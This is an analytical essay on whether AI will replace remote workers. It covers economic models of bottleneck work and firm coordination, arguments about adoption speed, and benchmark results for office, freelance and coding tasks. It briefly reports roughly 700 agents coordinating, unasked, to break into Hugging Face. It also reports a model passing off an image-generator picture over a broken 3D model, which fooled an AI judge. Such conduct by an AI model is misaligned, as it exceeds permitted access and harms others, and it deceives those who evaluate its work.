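Employers can need far fewer workers long before AI can do every task in a job. If an insurer has 100 claims handlers and AI makes each of them 5.3 times as fast, 19 of them can process the same number of claims. The other 81 may lose their jobs, even though the insurer still employs claims handlers. A software company in the same position might keep everyone and produce five times as much software, because customers usually want more software, whereas processing insurance claims faster doesn't create more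 of them.

The formula assumes that somebody has to do the slow part, which may well be checking the AI's work. Christian Catalini of the MIT Sloan School of Management has modelled what happens when the cost of automation falls quickly but the cost of human checking doesn't. According to GlobeNewswire's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), he expects agents to work faster than people can audit them. He also warns that companies will be tempted to skip the audit, since an agent can look good on speed and volume while its unverified work piles up. A claims department could drop its human checks in an afternoon and might not discover the resulting errors for years.

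### Bottleneck and supplementary work

In a whole economy, the weak link might be an entire occupation. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) divides all work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs more bottleneck work to keep growing, and if the amount stays fixed while everything else expands, its value rises without limit. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, without its price rising indefinitely. Restrepo's possible bottlenecks include energy, logistics and science, while design, customer support, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

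Restrepo concludes that computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them, and that the only work left entirely to people is supplementary. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work, including physical work, with some finite amount of computing power, and he assumes that computing power grows without limit. As the rest of the economy expands, bottleneck work that only people can do becomes so valuable that automating it is worth almost any amount of computing power.

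So a weak link protects a worker only until AI can do it and there is enough computing power to spare. After that, the worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose computers can do all human work, and doing it would take 100 units of computing power. If the economy has 100 units, workers earn half of all income. With 900 units they earn a tenth, and with 9,900 a hundredth, even if nobody's pay falls. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI if skill and computing power are the only scarce resources, but some workers can lose a great deal.

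How they lose it depends on what is scarce during the transition. If computing power is scarce, using AI for a task becomes worthwhile only some time after AI is able to do it, and wages move smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is knowing how to automate each task, firms automate a task as soon as they can, and wages jump.

In the second case, the accountant might do well for years. AI takes over matching payments, so he spends more time on unusual contracts. Then it takes over the contracts too, and he spends his time working with the auditors. His pay could rise or fall at each step. Once AI can also work with the auditors, he has no other task to move to, and his pay must drop to the cost of the computing power needed to do his work. Someone watching only his salary might see no sign of trouble before then.

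Economists disagree about whether customers will insist on people for some work. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *What remains scarce after AGI?* that people would remain scarce in what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer is paying for. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a system worked like a team of the world's best, knew you perfectly and never got tired. Either way, a preference for people would protect few remote workers, because few customers care whether a human did work such as matching their payment to an invoice.

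### Why a team can beat a better AI

Imas also extends the argument from jobs to companies. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Imas, Koh and Legg argue that the economy will change dramatically when AI agents get good enough at coordinating, not just at doing tasks. Their technical paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), explains the argument with an imaginary economy of 14 people.

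Six of them are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing. Six are writers, who score 1 at coding and 9 at writing. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both but are very good at getting people to work together. A firm takes the average of its members' scores for each skill, and its competence is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A low score in one skill pulls the harmonic mean down sharply, so a coder or a writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would therefore be more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than the firm. Imas and colleagues call the firm's advantage mosaic intelligence.

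There is some evidence that real people complement each other in this way. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a test from the essay in which 100 people answered questions in six areas. Doing well in one area was a weak predictor of doing well in the others, and complementary pairs did 32% better than random pairs.

The formula also shows how little a coding breakthrough can do by itself. An AI with a coding score of 100 and a writing score of 1 has a competence of 1.98, hardly better than the human coder's 1.8, and no coding score could raise it to 2. But a firm with one copy of this AI and three writers has a competence of about 11, more than twice that of the best human team. In this economy, an Automated Coder would be extremely useful to people who could do the rest of the work. It would hurt the six coders but might greatly benefit the writers.

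Coordination matters because it limits the size of a firm. Larger firms can divide up the work more finely, but their members have to spend more time keeping track of each other. In the example, the size at which a firm gets the most from each member is

1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

| Average coordination | Best size of firm |
| --- | --- |
| 0.75, as for the coders and writers | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
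| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Below 1, better coordination makes the best firm larger. At 1, the limit on firm size disappears, and above 1, a single firm of AI agents could serve an entire large market more cheaply than anyone else. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". It doesn't have to be better than the best people at any task. An AI that was better than everyone at coding and writing but coordinated no better than people would make firms more productive without making them larger.

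Employment is a poor early sign of these changes. In the example, when AI only matches the average person working alone, all 14 people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

Today's agents seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord which imply that doubling the number of agents on a problem multiplies their output by only about 1.4 to 1.6. Those estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. But in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents divided up the work of breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Infobae suggests that agents can already coordinate when they get an immediate signal of success or failure, but not when they have to weigh a company's sales against its costs and risks. People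 who think coding is an easy case see the same weakness in single agents.

The numbers in the model are illustrative, and Imas and colleagues say its scenarios aren't forecasts. The model also includes only one type of AI, which may make human teams look safer than they are. An AI company could train one system to code and another to write, then combine their strengths as a human team does.

Workers can also lose their jobs at points other than the threshold. In one version of the example, Imas and colleagues raise the wage people could get elsewhere and hold the AI's task scores at 4. All twelve specialists have work until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made up only of AI become cheaper than firms made up only of people and all twelve lose their jobs at once. In another version, they improve the AI's task skills instead, and a mixed firm lets its specialists go gradually.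 So displacement in the model is gradual when firms mix people and AI, but sudden when AI-only firms drive human-only ones out of business.

### Forty years of electric factories

The best-known argument for a slow transition comes from history. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that no milestone a company could reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He made this argument in a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

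Narayanan describes four stages in a technology's spread through the economy. Developers first improve what AI models can do. They then build products around the models, such as coding agents. Early users work out what the products are good for, as programmers did when they found that casually prompting an agent was a bad way to write serious software. In the last stage, which he calls adaptation, companies reorganise around the technology. He thinks this takes decades and hasn't really begun even in software, where people adopted agents early.

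Narayanan's main example is electricity. Factories used to run all their machines from one large steam engine, through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric power source and changing nothing else, with disappointing results. The large gains came about 40 years later, from factories laid out around the assembly line. These needed power wherever the machines were, as well as new ways of training, hiring and firing people, and new labour laws. Narayanan points out that people now call AI agents "drop-in" replacements for workers, and that the drop-in approach is what failed with electricity.

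He does expect work to change. He speculates that if agents can write enormous programs without serious bugs, companies may make their own software and have little need for software companies. An Automated Coder could then transform the industry, but only as fast as thousands of customers changed how they worked.

Narayanan says his framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, though he isn't very worried about that. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), he and Kapoor had already argued that no level of capability would bring sudden effects. The AI Futures Project could accept everything Narayanan says about factories and still expect a sudden transition, because its forecasts depend on AI rapidly improving itself.

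### The reply that a worker is not a tool

Aschenbrenner's reply in *Situational Awareness* is the strongest, because he accepts that adopting most technology is slow. He thinks that until the drop-in remote worker arrives, companies will have to do a lot of tedious work to get anything out of AI, such as changing their procedures, connecting the models to their software and teaching their staff to use them. He expects a drop-in worker to need none of this, because companies already know how to take on a new employee without reorganizing.

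He adds that AI companies may build the drop-in worker before other companies finish this tedious work. Many would then still be struggling with the earlier tools when a system arrives that doesn't need them to change, and AI's economic value could jump. On this account, slow adoption today is no evidence that adoption will be slow later. An AI worker might also help companies redesign how they work, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory.

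The argument depends on the term "drop-in". A system that made a company reorganise wouldn't count as a drop-in worker, so it is true almost by definition that companies could adopt one quickly. The actual disagreement is about whether AI companies will build such a system before everyone else has adapted to something less convenient. Today's agents don't qualify, and even Microsoft, which sells AI, wants to reorganise to use them. Its chief executive said in November 2026 that he was not trying to replace jobs one by one and wanted the remaining staff to manage agents, Infobae reports.

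The ability to replace remote workers might also come in stages. When Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu about the future of remote work, Besiroglu said his forecast depended on whether a drop-in remote worker had to do literally everything that people can do remotely, or just most of it. Erdil meant literally everything, and he expected that to take decades. If AI reaches this ability one occupation at a time, the change could be sudden for the people in each occupation but gradual for the economy as a whole.

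Even a perfect drop-in worker needs chips to run, and if computing power is scarce, AI companies will sell it first to whoever pays most. For the first few years, an AI able to do an accountant's job might instead do a surgeon's paperwork or run an AI researcher's experiments. This is the smooth transition Restrepo describes, and it would slow adoption even if no company had to change anything to use the AI.

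However, the need to reorganise can't delay the replacement of workers if replacement doesn't require existing companies to adopt AI. In the sudden case of the model by Imas and colleagues, human firms lose their customers to new firms that never had employees, rather than slowly learning to use AI. An insurer might need 20 years to reorganise its claims department, but a competitor without one might take its customers sooner. The competitor would still need a licence, capital and customers' trust, so this seems more likely to happen first in something like translation than in insurance.

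Narayanan and Aschenbrenner could both be right. Replacing people one at a time might eliminate many jobs quickly, while the larger productivity gains came only after companies reorganized around AI. For remote workers that would be worse than either forecast alone, because they would lose jobs long before most of the new wealth arrived.

### How much of the wage bill is software

The two milestones also differ greatly in how much work they could affect. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used surveys of what each occupation involves to estimate that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. Those jobs pay more than average and account for 46% of all wages.

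The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.66 million software developers in May 2023, with average pay of about $138,000. It counted about 152 million employees in total, with average pay of about $65,500. The last row of the table applies Dingel and Neiman's 46% to the 2023 total.

| Group | Approximate annual wages | Share of all US wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software developers | $230 billion | 2.3% |
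| All employees | $9.9 trillion | 100% |
| Jobs that people could do from home | $4.6 trillion | 46% |

By this measure, remote work is about 20 times as large as software development. The ratio is rough, partly because Dingel and Neiman counted nearly all teaching jobs as remote work, and a school that can teach online for a few months may not want to do so permanently. But even if half of the $4.6 trillion were excluded, remote work would still be ten times as large. An AI that replaced every software developer in the country and did nothing else would save employers a little over 2% of what they pay in wages.

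But wages may understate what an Automated Coder would be worth. Software automates other people's work, and very cheap software might automate much more of it. An accounting firm that could never afford a custom program might have one written in an hour. And if automated coding speeds up AI research as much as Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, the $230 billion figure is almost irrelevant.

### Research or everything else

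Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the idea that AI will matter most in research. Its argument covers both where the value will come from and the order in which work will be automated, and the second part directly challenges forecasts that AI will automate coding first, then research, then everything else.

Epoch AI argues that automating the work employers spend the most on would create the most value. It notes that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development. Research also accounts for a small share of American productivity growth. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research paid for by private firms, and academic work suggests that public research added about as much again,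 which brings the total to only about a fifth of the growth. Much of the rest came from giving workers more and better equipment.

Epoch AI argues that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. It reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four require work such as handling toxic materials, running studies and preparing tissue samples. In its view, an AI that could do all of that could already do most ordinary jobs. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before fully taking over research.

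The medical scientist is a convenient example for the argument. AI researchers, by contrast, don't handle toxic materials and do most of their work on a computer. Critics of the argument also think AI companies might automate AI research unusually early, partly because, as with coding, the workers are highly paid and the companies know the work themselves. The field is also lightly regulated, and the companies have their own records of the work to train on.

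Their most interesting objection is that research may not have the usual kind of weak link. A surgeon who fails one time in ten is dangerous, but a researcher who has nine bad ideas and one brilliant one succeeds if someone can test all ten. An AI could therefore be valuable in research while still being too unreliable to process claims. However, testing ideas takes chips, so research can have a bottleneck even if its bad ideas are harmless.

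The growth figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure what research contributed when only people did it. A company with a million automated researchers would be well outside the data. Critics add that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to measured output, and that rival governments may care more about weapons and chips than about growth.

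Epoch AI pointed out that decades of better programming tools had not produced an explosion of research. That was a reasonable point before coding agents became good, but METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed now counts against it, at least for AI research. The finding doesn't count against the claim about value, since even doubling the speed of progress at one company leaves the other 98% of the wage bill unchanged.

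If Epoch AI is right about the order, AI should be doing large numbers of ordinary office jobs before any AI company can run its research without people. But an AI company could have a Superhuman AI Researcher while insurers are still hiring claims handlers if the AI Futures Project is right.

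## Whether coding skill carries over to other remote work

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is excellent at coding, but its results on other remote work depend heavily on the test. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, graders rarely preferred the human's work to Fable 5's. On the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, human judges rated Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's only 15.8% of the time.

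A reader could conclude from the GDPval result alone that coding skill had carried over to nearly everything, or from the index alone that it had hardly carried over at all. Much of the difference comes from what the tests include and who grades them.

### Projects that clients had paid for

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, hired 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, then added a few projects from elsewhere. They started with 550 projects and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took hundreds of hours.

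One client wanted five short animations of a pair of earbuds with replaceable batteries. Another wanted six furniture layouts for an apartment, with a lighting plan for the best one. A third wanted an interactive map of the countries in the World Happiness Report.

To score an AI's work, three people compare it with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority thinks the AI did at least as well as the professional. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but an AI could satisfy every item and still produce something that looked amateurish.

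The index leaves out a lot of remote work:

- work that needs contact with the client, such as tutoring
- work that needs a team, such as project management
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking
- back-end, desktop and mobile software, which the judges couldn't view in a browser
- most legal work, for privacy reasons
- content writing, because AI could already do many of the projects

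Leaving writing out of the index makes AI look worse than it is at remote work in general, while leaving out work with clients and colleagues probably makes it look better. Leaving out most software makes the index more useful for judging whether coding skill carries over, because the remaining work is mainly video, 3D models, graphic design, games, audio and architecture. But the index has no bookkeeping or customer service, so a model could score 100% without having done either.

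### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The table gives some of the scores from Scale Labs' official leaderboard for the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects.

| Agent | Automation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
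| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best score rose sixfold in about eight months. The first published figure for Fable 5 was slightly higher, at 16.1%, but covered only 218 projects. The leaderboard has no score for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes the scores as being in the low single digits, which is out of date.

With only 240 projects, luck affects the results a good deal. If the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 12% to 21%, which is still far above Manus's.

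A bigger complication is that the newer models had much more help. In 2025 an agent could spend at most $30 on a project, and spent $2.34 on average. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest agents got up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised each piece as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Some of the sixfold rise must come from these changes, but they can't explain why Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, which had the same kind of help.

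The set-up also somewhat supports the idea that code is a general tool. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the same agents that programmers use, and added only a way to see the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. These coding agents worked on projects such as designing engagement rings and drawing floor plans. In 2025, GPT-5 had done better by typing commands than with a screen and mouse, though only by four projects to two.

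The agents still fail on most projects. In 2025 the judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the work and missing parts in 35.7%, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The newer work is much better, but the Center for AI Safety published three examples from Fable 5 and thought a client would reject all three. One is a ring that looks good in the picture, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude.

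### A judge that missed the fakes

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and assessed whether a client would accept them. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until the results for four earlier models matched the human verdicts, then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Models | Human judges | AI judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
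| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it gave the newer ones two to three times the score they deserved. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. A client wanted a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, while its 3D model was a malformed, untextured shape. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right program would notice this at once, but AI is still bad at using such programs, whether it is doing the work or judging it.

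An AI judge can therefore be accurate on old models but badly wrong on new ones, whose mistakes are harder to see. This is a good reason to be careful with the best GDPval scores, which AI also graded.

### Office tasks with full instructions

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 test tasks, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. On 220 of these tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison. In October 2025 they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

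The later result for Fable 5 would mean that AI went from about half to more than 95% in well under a year. In 2025, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But that check used 2025 models, and the judge for the freelance projects also did well until it graded newer models. The tests are too different to correct the 95% by simply dividing it by two or three. Fable 5 is probably very good at these tasks, but human experts would probably rate its work lower than the AI graders did.

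The tasks also come with nearly everything the AI needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that relies on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 had to work out for itself where to find the data and what the result should look like, and it performed worse. The accountant's contract, part lease and part service, would be much easier if someone first explained which parts mattered.

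A high score on such tasks is still worth a lot, although less than it seems. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to check the AI's version. If people try GPT-5 once and do the task themselves whenever its work isn't good enough, the expected time in minutes is

4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360

where 4.5 is the time GPT-5 takes and 0.39 is its success rate. They would work only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With a success rate of 95%, they would work about three times as fast, and nearly all of the remaining time would go on checking.

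*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI less help, because the agent has to find what it needs among shared files and applications. It tests AI on 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. In January 2026 the best of eight agents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 24.0% of the tasks at the first attempt.

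That score comes from models several generations old, and newer figures are hard to compare with it. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains that an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and that the public leaderboard uses more reasoning and newer tools than the paper's experiments did. *AutoSwarm* (2026) uses only the 80 banking tasks from a later version of the test, and reports a mean score, which gives an agent credit for each criterion it meets. An agent that met nine out of ten criteria on every task would have a mean score of 90% and a pass rate of zero.

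### Why 20.6% and 72.6% can't be compared

The same problem makes scores on the XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) easy to misread. It tests whether AI can do 108 tasks on an ordinary computer, with email, banking sites, team chat and desktop programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

One task that an accountant would recognise is claiming back an employee's travel expenses. The agent has to read the company's rules, find the receipts in the employee's email, match them to bank charges and fill in an old web form. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the employee can claim. The employee's details appear only in an earlier report, and the records contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask about before submitting anything.

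The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit on the same run. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. That score is also for partial credit, so the comparable figure for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%, not 20.6%.

The two models also took different tests. Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 tasks in the June version, while Astra attempted only the tasks in an August version that work without internet access. The fair comparisons for Astra are with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% on the same subset, and Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2%. OpenAI's table doesn't show how many tasks any of them completed.

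You can't work out how many tasks an agent completed from its partial credit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) defines completion as a final score of exactly 1 on a task, and partial credit as the average score over all tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checkpoints per task. If they all counted equally, an agent that passed 20 of the 27 on every task would complete nothing but earn 74% in partial credit, the same as an agent that did 74% of the tasks perfectly and ignored the rest.

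Real agents show the same pattern to a lesser degree. In the original study, four runs earned between 48.9% and 49.5% in partial credit but completed between 13.0% and 18.5% of the tasks. Of the four, GPT-5.5's run earned the most partial credit and completed the fewest tasks.

Completion matters more to an employer, because an expense claim with 20 correct fields and seven wrong ones might take longer to repair than to redo. The agents were also expensive, with Opus 4.8 costing about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it completed.

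According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents failed mostly because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. These problems had little to do with coding or with clicking the right button. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

GPT-5.5's results are also an indirect test of code as a general tool, because the model spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other software. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks, against 31% for Opus 4.7, but it also finished fewer. In one purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the data inside a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's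 approval. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but code seems to help an agent get partway through a task quickly and help much less with finishing it.

### Six thousand ordinary tasks

The strongest evidence for broad progress comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech. From the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, the researchers kept 6,648 tasks that were at least partly text and on which AI seemed likely to save 10% or more of the time. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 AI models, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes.

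Across all the models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models improved from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models were better by similar amounts in nearly all kinds of work.

| Type of job | Answers a manager would accept | Average time for a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
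| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Law | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

AI did no better in computing than in business and finance, which includes accounting. This would be very surprising if AI were far better at coding than at other work.

However, the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, with all the information in the question and no files to open. They couldn't write a program, run it and fix it. The study therefore measures something close to knowledge and judgement in written answers, where models may never have been much better at coding than at other work. It leaves out agents, which gave programmers an unusually large benefit.

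If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to give acceptable answers to 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Even so, AI began improving at a broad range of self-contained office tasks well before any company had an Automated Coder, which people who think coding is a special case have to explain.

### When longer work isn't harder

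The study also found that task length made surprisingly little difference. When a task took a person ten times as long, the share of acceptable answers fell by only about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's software tasks and found a drop four times as large. A tenfold increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to about 34% on METR's tasks, but only to about 53% on their own.

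The time horizon isn't informative when the slope is this flat. The curve for all 41 models falls from about 63% success on one-hour tasks to 57% on ten-hour tasks, and reaches 50% only at about 100 hours. A mixed group of models, some of them from 2023, would therefore have a 50% horizon of two and a half working weeks. At an 80% success rate, even the best models had a horizon of no more than about five minutes.

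The time horizon doesn't work as a measure for the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that AI's success rate stayed level or rose slightly with length. If the rate is flat at 15.8%, it never crosses 50%, so the model has no 50% horizon. If the rate rises with length, the model would be more reliable on projects longer than its horizon than on shorter ones.

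Whether current agents can do a job seems to depend far more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person. A skilled musician can write down a tune fairly quickly, and a person can test a video game by playing it, but agents do both badly. Yet they can produce in minutes digital art or code that would take a person hours. METR's tasks are all fairly similar, so the longer ones are mostly harder versions of the shorter ones, but an animation and a floor plan that each take 12 hours have hardly anything else in common.

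| Test | AI's success as tasks take people longer |
| --- | --- |
| METR's software tasks | Falls steeply |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20–24% for the better models below 45 minutes, zero above 163 minutes |
| GDPval | Highest below two hours, then falls steadily |
| MIT FutureTech's text tasks | Falls slightly |
| Remote Labor Index | Level or slightly rising |

The result for the freelance projects could still change, because Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of them, which leaves only a handful in each length group. Groups this small could easily hide a gentle downward slope, though they would be less likely to hide one as steep as METR's.

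OSWorld 2.0 looks more like coding, but even there, task length explains only part of the difficulty. Of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents. One task required closing an advertisement that moved around the screen. By the time an agent had looked at a screenshot and decided where to click, the advertisement had moved.

When METR compared domains in 2025, it estimated that leading models had time horizons of around an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. As Mertens and colleagues point out, METR didn't report how steeply success fell as tasks got longer on each test. Without that information, it's hard to judge the thirtyfold gap, which would matter a lot if success fell steeply on both kinds of test but very little if it barely fell on one of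 them.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

Growth is easier to compare using the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks, since every test provides those. On the freelance projects, the odds rose from about 1:39 to about 1:5 in eight months, nearly three doublings. For coding, the odds have to be derived from the time horizon. If the odds halve whenever a task gets twice as long, a horizon that doubles every four months also doubles the odds on any given task every four months. Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data that the odds fall more slowly than that as tasks get longer, in which case they would take about eight and a half months to double.

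| Work | Period | Time for the odds of success to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text tasks in many occupations | Mid-2024 to late 2025 | About 2 years |
| Software tasks of a fixed length | Recent models | 4 to 9 months |
| Freelance projects | October 2025 to mid-2026 | About 3 months |

The first row suggests that the gap between AI's coding skill and its skill at other work was widening until late 2025, and the last row suggests that it has been narrowing since. But the rows cover different work as well as different periods, and the freelance figure starts from only six successes and includes the benefit of better tools. If half of the improvement in odds came from the tools, the models alone would have doubled their odds of success in a little over four months, about as fast as the fastest estimate for coding.

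Comparing two models on the same day avoids some of these problems. OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored an average of 10.6 percentage points higher than Sol on the five coding tests with percentage scores, and 9.8 points higher on the eight tests of computer use and professional work. One of those eight is Agents' Last Exam, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes as more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, done with real software. Astra scored 59.3% on it and Sol scored 53.6%. OpenAI chose the tests and some give partial credit, but coding doesn't appear to be improving much faster than computer use and professional work.

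Agents still appear to have much shorter horizons on computer-use tasks than on software tasks. By mid-2026, leading agents succeeded on about 80% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, whose median task takes a person two minutes, but on less than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take up to 45 minutes. If a horizon is meaningful for this work, theirs was somewhere between two and 45 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's software tasks, more than 20 times as long, though it is a stronger model. The gap might be slightly smaller than the thirtyfold gap of 2025, or much larger.

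Most likely, AI's rate of improvement at other remote work mostly caught up with its rate at coding during 2026, but its skill at that work is still far behind. For the accountant, the rate of improvement probably matters more. If AI improves at his work as fast as it does at coding, its accounting could be only a year or two behind its coding. But the evidence for rapid improvement comes mostly from design projects and a company's own tests, and none of it covers a whole month of accounting.

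### Practice on code or practice on everything

Fast progress outside coding still doesn't prove that coding skill carries over, because AI companies may be training their models on other work as well. OpenAI says that Astra had targeted training for professional environments, and some of its gains seem to come from training on specific tasks. For example, its score on a test of reading printed sheet music rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1 in a single generation, and more training on fixing bugs is unlikely to have caused that.

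The difference matters for forecasts. If each kind of work needs its own practice, AI might take much longer to reach obscure occupations.

An AI company could test whether coding skill carries over by training two copies of the same model. One would get extra practice only on code, and the other would get the same amount of practice on a mixture of work, such as 3D design, bookkeeping and expense claims. People would then judge both copies on kinds of freelance projects and office tasks that neither had practised, without knowing which copy had done the work. If the coding copy did about as well as the other, and much better than the original model, that would show that coding skill carries over. If it improved only at code, forecasters would have little reason to use coding as a guide to other remote work.

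Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they could learn a lot from human judges. OpenAI could ask experts to grade Astra on GDPval without knowing whose work they were reading, as experts did for Opus 4.1. Scale Labs could report each new model's automation rate separately for projects that mainly need code and projects that don't. Coding would have been a good early sign for this kind of work if the rate for the other projects passed 50% within a year or so of the coding rate doing so, and a bad one if the coding rate approached 100% while the other stayed near 20%.

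## Whether success on tasks adds up to doing a job

Even if AI became as good at every other kind of office task as it is at coding, an employer still wouldn't know whether it could fill a vacancy. A test measures how often an AI's work passes a check, but an employer needs someone who can produce work that other people can use every week and decide what to do next. This gap is easiest to measure in software, where AI performs best and programs do much of the checking.

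### Code that passes its tests but not a review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI proposes a change to a project's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In a real project, a maintainer responsible for the code would also read the change and decide whether to accept it.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

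Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. This time the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without it.

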